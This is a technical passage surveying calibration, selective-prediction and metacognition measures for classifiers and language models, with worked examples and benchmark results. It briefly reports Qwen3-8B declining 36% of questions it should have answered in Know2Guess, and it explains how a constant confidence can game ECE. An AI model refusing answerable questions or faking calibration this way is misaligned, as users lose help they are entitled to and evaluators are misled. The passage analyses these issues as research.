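The average shrinks because most of the probabilities it covers are near zero and nearly correct, such as a 0.01% chance that a photo of a dog shows a teapot. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 1% or 0.1%. Without a threshold, class-wise errors from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

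Top-label calibration errors cover less of what a model predicts when the task is harder. Nixon and colleagues trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits and gave some of the digits random labels, at 40 levels of noise. As accuracy fell, the models spread their probability over more digits, and top-label ECE left out a larger share of the sizeable probabilities.

Measuring each predicted class separately can also change how well a recalibration method appears to work. Histogram binning replaces a model's confidence with the accuracy of similarly confident answers on held-out examples. On CIFAR-10, it cut ordinary ECE from 2.4 points to 0.7. When Nixon and colleagues calculated the top-label error separately for each predicted class, the average fell only from 3.0 to 2.1. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures, so ECE overstates the improvement.

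The same variant name can refer to different calculations. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), widely used code for static calibration error pools the classes before calculating the gaps, while the paper that defined the metric keeps them separate. Readers comparing two published figures may need to check the code.

### Three remaining links to accuracy

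ECE can't be smaller than the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. If the formula kept the plus and minus signs of the gaps, the weighted sum would equal that difference exactly. Sumler and colleagues describe this signed version as a separate measure. Overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in the signed sum but not in ECE, so

RMS calibration error ≥ ECE ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|.

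If a model gives 85% confidence to every answer, its expected and RMS calibration errors are both 75 points on a test where it gets 10% right, 45 points where it gets 40% right and 15 points where it gets 70% right. A model that always sounds confident will therefore look better calibrated on a very hard test, such as Humanity's Last Exam, as it gets more answers right. The improvement is real, because the model's confidence is closer to its accuracy, but it shows only that the model knows more. The model still can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

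The link between accuracy and calibration error depends on confidence rising more slowly than accuracy. If accuracy rises from 10% to 40% while average confidence rises from 60% to 90%, the error is at least 50 points both before and after. The link can also reverse on easy tests. A model that always reports 85% confidence has an error of zero at 85% accuracy and 10 points at 95%. Reporting average confidence and accuracy alongside calibration error would let readers see how much of a change in the error comes from the gap between them.

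High accuracy also limits how much overconfidence can raise ECE. If confidence is above the success rate in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Confidence can't go above 100%, so ECE can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, which is 60 points for a model with 40% accuracy, 10 points at 90% and 2 points at 98%. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer reaches this limit, so two such models with different accuracy have different ECEs even though they assign confidence in the same way.

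RMS calibration error has a looser limit, the square root of 1 minus accuracy, which is about 14 points at 98% accuracy. Suppose a model gives 98% of its answers with 100% confidence, all of them right, and the other 2% with 90% confidence, all of them wrong. Its ECE is 1.8 points and its RMS error is 12.7 points. Neither limit applies to underconfidence. A model that is right 98% of the time but always gives 60% confidence has an error of 38 points by both measures.

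The third link to accuracy comes from random noise in the measurement. Suppose a model gives 50% confidence to 100 answers, and each really has a 50% chance of being right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it will rarely get exactly 50 right. The share it gets right has a variance of a(1 − a)/n, where a is the true success rate and n is the number of answers in the bin. On average, therefore,

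measured squared gap = true squared gap + a(1 − a)/n.

The table shows the error that this noise alone produces in one perfectly calibrated bin, as the square root of a(1 − a)/n.

| Answers in the bin | 50% accuracy | 90% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 6.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

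If two perfectly calibrated models take the same short test, the one with 90% accuracy will typically look better calibrated by RMS error than the one with 50%. ECE has the same problem to a slightly smaller degree. In a bin of 100 answers, noise adds about 4 points to ECE at 50% accuracy and 2.4 points at 90%. The effect is much weaker when the true gap between confidence and accuracy is large. For example, a true gap of 20 points in a bin of 100 answers at 50% accuracy typically gives an RMS error of about 20.6 points.

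Across a whole test, the excess in the squared error is the average of a(1 − a) over the bins, multiplied by the number of bins and divided by the number of answers. Doubling the number of bins roughly doubles the excess. Researchers can't solve the problem of hidden errors just by using more bins, because on a limited test each bin would have fewer answers and be noisier.

These links are much weaker than the one between accuracy and the Brier score, so ECE doesn't have to improve whenever accuracy does. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared 523 image classifiers in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*. They used ECE partly because, they write, overall accuracy does not affect it as it affects the Brier score. As models became larger and more accurate, ECE got worse in the DLA family but better in the XCiT family. The formula alone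 can't explain these opposite trends, so the models' design or training must matter too.

### Correcting for the size of the test

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction for noise that meteorologists had already proposed. It subtracts s(1 − s)/(n − 1) from the squared gap in each bin, where s is the observed share of correct answers. On average, this equals the excess a(1 − a)/n exactly. Kumar and colleagues prove that, without the correction, the number of answers needed for a good estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, but with the correction it grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 would then take about 10 times as many answers instead of 100 times.

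The correction deals only with noise. The model that always gives 85% confidence still has an error of 75 points at 10% accuracy, because that is its true error. Better bins and larger tests can't change that error or the limit on how overconfident an accurate model can be.

Roelofs and colleagues tested which estimates come closest to the true calibration error by running simulations in which they knew that error. They fitted smooth curves to the results of ten image classifiers and used the curves to generate artificial answers. The standard estimate was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, as the formula for noise would suggest. Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins on all three image datasets, for every binned method they tested.

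They also proposed a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. This assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones. The method's average absolute bias was about 31% smaller than that of the meteorologists' correction, although the correction did better for perfectly calibrated models.

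The choice of ECE estimate affected practical decisions. Roelofs and colleagues used each estimate to pick one of three repair methods for each of the ten classifiers. They picked the best method for three classifiers with the standard estimate and for seven with the new one. However, they used fitted curves to judge which method was best, so that judgement was also an estimate.

In a separate simulation, they found that detecting a calibration error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers, even with their own method. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors of more than 10 points. The simulated confidence was spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the numbers will differ for other models, but the results are a reason to be cautious about small tests. KalshiBench has 300 questions, too few to measure a gap of a few points reliably.

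Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, measured the same image classifiers on test sets of different sizes. Estimates from most measures, including ECE, class-wise errors and noise-corrected RMS error, changed with test set size. So did the apparent benefit of recalibrating a model. By some measures, recalibration appeared to make calibration worse on small test sets but better on larger ones.

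Only two measures stayed stable. One was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov calibration error, which needs no bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness, and takes the total's largest distance from zero, divided by the number of answers. After the last answer, the total divided by the number of answers equals average confidence minus accuracy, so this error can't be smaller than the gap between them either. The always-85% model would still score 75 points at 10% accuracy.

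The other stable measure was the square root of the full-vector Brier score, which Gruber and Buettner propose as an upper bound on the calibration error of all the predicted probabilities. Because it also depends on accuracy, it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models, but it works well for comparing one model before and after certain kinds of recalibration.

Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed smooth ECE, which replaces bins with a smooth curve. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) describes the method behind their smoothed reliability diagrams. To estimate the success rate at 70% confidence, the method averages the outcomes of all the answers but gives more weight to those with confidence close to 70%. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls as confidence moves away from 70%. Without bins, a small change in confidence can't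 move an answer across a boundary and make the score jump.

The bandwidth can affect the measured gap as much as the bins did. In the example with 450 wrong answers at 52% confidence and 550 right ones at 58%, a smooth curve with a bandwidth of 0.1 would show an average gap of about 1.5 points. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the gap would be about 14 points, still far below the true 46.5. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* used 0.1 and found that the smooth diagram mostly agreed with the binned one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixed the bandwidth at 0.05 for a study of language models.

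### A calibration error of zero with no information

The model that always reports 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though its confidence can't be used to find errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention this as a weakness of ECE that the Brier score doesn't share. Anyone with a set of marked answers can exploit this weakness by calculating the share that are correct and attaching that number to every future answer.

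Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this on a popular image classifier. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, then replaced all its confidence values with that number and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. They measured the result on 40,000 other pictures.

| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Smooth ECE | Full-vector Brier score | Log loss |
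|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14% | 9.42 points | 9.44 points | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59 points | 2.60 points | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same number every time | 85.14% | 0.18 points | 0.18 points | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant confidence has a much lower ECE than temperature scaling and leaves accuracy unchanged. Smooth ECE and ECE with equal-count bins give the same misleading result, because the constant does remove the calibration error. The Brier score and log loss both get much worse, because a constant confidence has no resolution.

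Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers on calibration report only accuracy and ECE or similar measures, at least in the main text. Readers can't tell from these measures whether a recalibration method is useful or just gives every prediction the same confidence. Chidambaram and Ge don't suggest that the papers' findings are wrong, and later work has confirmed many of them. They recommend reporting the Brier score or log loss alongside any calibration error.

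A constant confidence also stops working when accuracy changes. A model that always gives 85% confidence because it got 85% right on one test will have a calibration error of 45 points on a harder test where it gets 40% right. Testing on questions of varying difficulty would therefore expose a model that uses a single constant. A model that uses a different constant for each subject would be harder to catch.

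Gruber and Buettner avoid the problem by considering only repairs that never turn two different sets of probabilities into the same one. Temperature scaling meets this condition, but giving every input the same probabilities does not. They prove that such a repair changes the full-vector Brier score by exactly as much as it changes the squared calibration error of the full probabilities, because the score's accuracy component stays the same. In Chidambaram and Ge's test, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0078, so the squared calibration error fell by about the same amount.

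## Selective prediction and ranking measures

Selective prediction means letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. This lowers the error rate on the questions it answers only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, so a model that always reports 70% confidence gains nothing from it. Ranking measures describe how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The best known, AUROC, has no accuracy term in its formula, but a model's AUROC can still change when its accuracy does.

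### A risk–coverage curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Each row shows the coverage and risk if the model gave only that answer and the ones above it.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Risk |
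|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 40% | 25.0% |
| 85% | Right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 75% | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 70% | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 60% | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Risk doesn't always rise with coverage. The error at 90% confidence raises risk to 25%, and the next three answers, all correct, lower it again. At full coverage the model answers every question, so risk equals its overall error rate of 30%.

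The area under this curve, AURC, is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. Here it is 0.153. A model that ranked all seven right answers above the three wrong ones would still have an AURC of 0.065, because the average includes the coverage levels at which it gives the wrong answers. Excess AURC is the actual AURC minus this minimum, which is 0.088 here.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For example, seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. If the correct answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs and lower confidence in the other five, the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, and one that gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong answer scores 1.

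Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its accuracy at or above a target. The model in the table can answer 30% of the questions at a target of 95%, and 70% at a target of 80%. This measure suits users who know how many errors they can tolerate. Galil and colleagues found an image classifier that was 99% accurate on the 47% of ImageNet pictures it was most confident about. Another network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach even 95% accuracy at any coverage.

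### Two models that divide the measures

Galil and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two invented models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives 95% confidence. Model B is right 40% of the time, but it gives 60% confidence when right and 40% when wrong.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
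| Brier score (full-vector) | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| Log loss | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| ECE | 0 | 40 points | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage at an accuracy above 95% | 0% | 40% | B |

The AURC of 0.23 for model B is a correction. The paper prints 0.12, which looks like a mistake. If a model with accuracy a sorts its answers perfectly, its risk is zero until coverage reaches a. After that, every additional answer is wrong, so the risk at coverage c is (c − a)/c. The area under that curve is

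best possible AURC = 1 − a + a ln(a),

which is 0.233 for an accuracy of 40%. The formula also agrees closely with two figures elsewhere in the same paper, 0.482 and 0.022 for perfectly sorted models with 20% and 80% accuracy. Model A has the better AURC with either figure.

Which model is more useful depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an investor earns $1 by acting on a right prediction. Over 100 predictions, model A earns her $95 minus the cost of five mistakes. If she uses model B and acts only on the predictions with 60% confidence, she earns $40 and makes no mistakes. Model B is the better choice only if each mistake costs more than $11. She must also have learned from past results that model B's 60% predictions are always right, because someone who took the figure literally might reject them too.

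AUROC and coverage at a fixed accuracy are of little use when a model has to answer every question. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast, where users need a probability for every day, so calibration or the Brier score is more informative. Coverage can also change abruptly with a small change in the accuracy target. Model A covers every question at a target of 95% and none at 95.1%.

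The ranking of real classifiers can also depend on the measure. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than a smaller model, ViT-B/32-SAM. But ViT-B/32-SAM is more than 95% accurate at any coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage.

### How much accuracy remains in AURC

AURC follows accuracy closely because the curve always ends at the model's overall error rate. Galil and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to develop better confidence scores, since a lower AURC may come from better ranking or just from more correct answers.

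Excess AURC removes only some of this dependence. If confidence carries no information, risk is 1 − a at every coverage, and so is the AURC. Subtracting the best possible AURC leaves

excess AURC with uninformative confidence = −a ln(a).

If a model's confidence does not help separate its correct answers from its wrong ones, its excess AURC is about 0.32 at 20% accuracy, 0.18 at 80% and 0.05 at 95%. The most accurate of these models gets a far better score than the others, although its confidence is equally useless. Excess AURC is highest at about 37% accuracy, so above that level it improves as accuracy rises, even if the confidence remains useless.

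Dividing excess AURC by −a ln(a) gives a normalised AURC, which at any accuracy is 0 for perfect sorting and 1 for uninformative confidence. Between these extremes, it still depends somewhat on accuracy. The next table is for a hypothetical model with only two confidence levels. It gives high confidence to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whatever its accuracy. The areas assume a random order among answers with the same confidence.

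| Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.161 | 0.50 | 0.352 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.292 | 0.139 | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.34 | 0.023 | 0.80 | 74% |

AUGRC is the area under a generalised risk–coverage curve, which plots wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of only those the model answers. The difference matters most at low coverage. If the most confident of ten answers is wrong, ordinary risk starts at 100% but generalised risk starts at 10%, so a single confident error affects the area much less.

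Each wrong answer adds to AUGRC in proportion to the share of answers ranked below it. On average, those include a fraction 1 − AUROC of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, which gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The second term depends only on accuracy. AUGRC is therefore a reasonable summary of a whole system that can decline questions, but it can't isolate how well the system's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

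Galil and colleagues recommend AUROC and coverage at a fixed accuracy for comparing models with different accuracy. The invented model supports using AUROC, which stays at 0.80 as accuracy rises, but not coverage. Its coverage at 95% accuracy rises from zero to 74% because a model that is already 90% accurate has few errors to remove. Two models with different coverage may therefore be equally good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

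### AUROC and the errors that remain

AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, so it can't detect overconfidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 100% confidence to its right answers and 99% to its wrong ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who read the 99% as a probability would trust the wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise note that AUROC stays the same if a model inflates all its confidence scores by the same amount, and for that reason they consider it less useful than calibration in deployment.

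Accuracy can also affect AUROC indirectly by changing which answers count as errors. In the ten-answer example, suppose the model's 60%-confidence answer had been wrong instead of right, with the same confidence. Accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, but AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.875 because the new error is near the bottom of the confidence ranking.

Ding and colleagues raised this objection to AUROC in 2019, and Galil and colleagues answer it in an appendix. Galil and colleagues argue that a real model would be unlikely to change its answer and keep exactly the same confidence, and they did not see the effect in the models they tested. They also argue that the higher score is deserved, because if every low-confidence answer is wrong and every high-confidence answer is right, users can tell which answers to trust, even though fewer answers are right. This is a good defence of AUROC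 as a measure of sorting, but in making it they concede that a model can improve its AUROC by getting more questions wrong.

A more accurate model can have a lower AUROC for a related reason. If training removes the errors that had low confidence scores, the remaining errors may be ones that the scores can't distinguish from correct answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives results for five OpenAI models on the same 108 questions.

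| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Undefined |

GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano but had a lower AUROC. However, GPT-4.1-mini made only four errors and GPT-4.1-nano only six, so one or two answers could account for the difference. AUROC cannot be computed for GPT-5.5 because it made no errors, which leaves no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Its average confidence was 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points, which a calibration error would measure.

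AUROC therefore becomes noisier as a model approaches perfect accuracy on a test, and at perfect accuracy it is undefined. Harder questions solve that problem but change the kind of error a model has to detect. Comparisons between models show no simple pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AUROC varied widely among language models and correlated imperfectly with accuracy. Among Galil and colleagues' image classifiers, AUROC improved with size in one family and worsened in another.

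### Psychology's version of the problem

Psychologists who study metacognition often use the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation to measure how well people judge their own answers. It compares every right answer with every wrong one, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the ten-answer model has a gamma of 0.52.

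Ties can make AUROC and gamma differ widely. The invented model with two confidence levels has an AUROC of 0.80, which the formula would convert to a gamma of 0.60, but its actual gamma is 0.88. Language models produce many ties when they state their confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites Dai's finding that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale were one of just three round numbers.

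Galil and colleagues converted published gamma values to AUROC and found that people typically score between 0.6 and 0.75. Their image classifiers scored between 0.77 and 0.88 on ImageNet and between 0.92 and 0.94 on the ten-category CIFAR-10. The researchers acknowledge that comparing people with classifiers on different tasks is somewhat unfair.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under noise, explains why the task matters so much. Suppose someone must decide whether a faint pattern tilts left or right. The theory assumes that each pattern gives her noisy evidence, that she picks the side the evidence favours, and that she is more confident when the evidence is stronger. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from left-tilting patterns and the average from right-tilting ones, in standard deviations of the noise. Clearer patterns increase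 d′.

As d′ increases, she makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones mostly come from weak evidence, so they have low confidence. Her AUROC improves even if she judges her own answers exactly as before. In the simplest version of the theory, an observer who uses all the evidence has these scores:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which Maniscalco and Lau introduced. It is the d′ at which an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence, would produce a person's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's own d′ gives the M-ratio. If someone performs the task with a d′ of 2, but her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as an ideal observer's would at a d′ of 1, her M-ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means her confidence reflects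 all the evidence behind her choices.

### Whether any measure is independent of performance

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from experiments in which people chose between two options and rated their confidence. To test whether the measures depend on performance, he compared easy and difficult versions of the same tasks in three datasets. A good measure should give similar results for both, since an easier task doesn't make someone a better judge of their own answers.

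The table gives the average change from the most difficult to the easiest version, in standard deviations. Statisticians usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Ratio to the expected value | Difference from the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 |

Signal detection theory predicts each measure's expected value from the person's performance. For meta-d′ the expected value is d′, so dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio. All the uncorrected measures, including meta-d′, rose steeply as the task became easier, so meta-d′ has to be divided by d′ to correct for performance. Dividing the measures by their expected values removed most of the dependence but overcorrected slightly, and subtracting the expected values overcorrected more. *Measuring metacognitive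 performance* similarly found, in simulations and experimental data, that the difference between meta-d′ and d′ depends heavily on performance and the M-ratio depends on it much less.

Meta-uncertainty had the smallest effect in Rahnev's test, 0.06. This measure comes from a model of how unsure people are about the quality of their own evidence. But it was much less precise than the other measures, so it needs more data. People's M-ratio scores vary from day to day. Even with 400 trials per estimate, the reliability between days was only 0.42, and researchers often consider anything below 0.5 poor. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect and that the choice should depend on the experiment.

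These results support using the M-ratio to compare easy and hard versions of one task. They are weaker evidence for using it to compare AI models, which differ in training and design as well as in how difficult a question is for them. Rahnev limited the test to changes in the stimulus because changing the task might affect people's actual ability to judge their answers.

### Metacognition measures for language models

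Servajean and Servajean applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The measure requires tasks with two possible answers, so they had the models decide whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. Each model answered 10,000 or 20,000 times per task and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. Every M-ratio was above 0.5 but significantly below 1, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much of the available information but not all.

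The model that was best at a task did not always make the best use of the evidence. DeepSeek was the best of the three at telling speech from writing, but its M-ratio was 0.21 lower than GPT-5's. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but Servajean and Servajean considered the difference too small to be practically meaningful. When they compared the models on the same task, AUROC mostly agreed with the M-ratio. The M-ratio's correction for d′ should matter more when d′ varies widely.

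Cacioli argues that the M-ratio does not apply to open-ended questions. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has no pair of alternatives from which to calculate d′. If researchers treat right and wrong answers as the two alternatives, they calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, and the ratio between them is close to 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli used the M-ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and later withdrew those results. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also reports M-ratio results for trivia questions, which are open to the same objection.

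As a replacement, Cacioli measures how much a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. The score is the share of that uncertainty removed. It is 0 if confidence carries no information about correctness and close to 1 if confidence almost completely separates right from wrong answers. Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions, using token probabilities as confidence. For three of the models, the paper also gives the model's accuracy on the half of its answers with the highest confidence.

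| Model | Accuracy | Information in confidence | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | Not given |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 80.1% |

Gemma was the most accurate of the four models when they answered every question, but the instruction-tuned Llama was more accurate than Gemma when both gave only the half of their answers they were most confident in. The information score ranked the models in the same order as AUROC, so AUROC, the simpler measure, would have led to the same conclusions on this test.

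Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which more accurate models had less informative confidence. That result came largely from faulty marking. The automatic scorer often rejected right answers inside longer sentences, and missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the marking, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its confidence fell from most informative of the four models to third. The rank correlation with accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on the trivia questions and was zero on a second set. With only four models, a correlation of 0.8 or more in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

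The corrected marking is still imperfect. In a check of 630 responses from seven models, 18.4% of the answers the scorer rejected were right. These errors affect any ranking measure, because a right answer marked wrong looks like a confident mistake.

### Declining to answer factual questions

Most users see a model's uncertainty only when it declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test of this behavior, *AA-Omniscience*, for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models can't use search or other tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

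The test has two main measures besides accuracy. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The overall index adds one point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and adds nothing for a partly right or declined one. It then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right was above one in three.

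Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero. The table combines figures from the paper with Claude 4.1 Opus's rate from the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers than the two more accurate models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate but had quite different hallucination rates.

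Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. General capability was also a poor predictor of hallucination rates. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten other tests, but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and generally weaker model, had one of the lowest rates, at 51%. The paper gives plots and examples but no correlation coefficients, so the strength of either relationship is unclear.

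Version 1.1 of the test, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Even so, the top index in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is 54, far above the 4.8 that led the original test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate, at 68%, but its index is 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and has a hallucination rate of about 69%. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

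A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model recognises what it doesn't know. A model that could answer 40% of the questions correctly but declined 60% of them at random would have an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 29%, almost the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku's figures. Nothing suggests that Haiku declines at random, but ruling that out would require knowing how many of the declined questions it could have answered. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, and its index of zero would have put it fourth in the original test.

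*Know2Guess* (2026) counts unnecessary refusals by including both questions a model should answer and questions it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. The newer Qwen3.5-9B balanced the two better, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered.

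## What comparisons across many models show

The formulas show how accuracy can affect each calibration measure, but not how much it does among real models. To find out, researchers score many models on the same questions and check whether the more accurate ones also look better calibrated. More accurate models nearly always have better Brier scores, but whether they also have lower calibration error depends on the questions, the models and how researchers measure confidence.

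### The calibration tests in *Safetywashing*

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. They gave each language model a capabilities score, one number that summarises its results on 12 general benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. To calculate it, they rescaled the results on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across models. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. A model's capabilities score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The chat models' scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

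For most safety benchmarks, they then calculated the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores, with safety scores adjusted so that higher always meant safer. They compared the results with the correlations between pairs of the general benchmarks, which averaged 67.5% among chat models. A safety benchmark with a similar figure is hard to distinguish from another test of capability. They called anything below 40% low. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%.

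To study calibration, Ren and colleagues replaced the capabilities score with each model's accuracy on the questions used to measure its calibration. The language models took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the image classifiers labelled ImageNet photos. The researchers subtracted each error score from 1, so a positive correlation means that more accurate models tended to have lower errors.

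| Models | Test | Accuracy and Brier score | Accuracy and RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 chat models | MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| 27 base models | MMLU | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Image classifiers | ImageNet | 98.5% | 15.2% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the Brier score is highly misleading for comparing different models. They recommend RMS calibration error instead, because it measures something distinct from accuracy. They accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare several fixes to a single model. The paper's main text gives the number of image classifiers as 44, but the appendix lists only 27 for the calibration tests.

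Their explanation of the Brier result doesn't quite match their definition of the score. They define the full-vector version, divided by the number of options, but explain its correlation by splitting the top-label version into calibration error and a refinement term. The difference matters for weak models, because a calibrated model's top-label score can get worse as its accuracy rises from 25% to 50%. The explanation does work with the full-vector score's own refinement term, which adds up q(1 − q) over all the options, where q is how often an option is correct when the model gives that set of probabilities. They also describe RMS calibration error as essentially the Brier score without the refinement term, but that is true only of the top-label score. Removing the refinement term from the full-vector score leaves the calibration error of all the probabilities, not just those of the chosen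 answers.

Using accuracy in place of the capabilities score has a bigger effect on what the table can establish. Among the chat models, MMLU accuracy has a correlation of 83.2% with the capabilities score. When three quantities describe the same models, two of their correlations limit the third. If a measure has correlation r with accuracy, and accuracy has correlation s with capability, then the measure's correlation with capability must lie within

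rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

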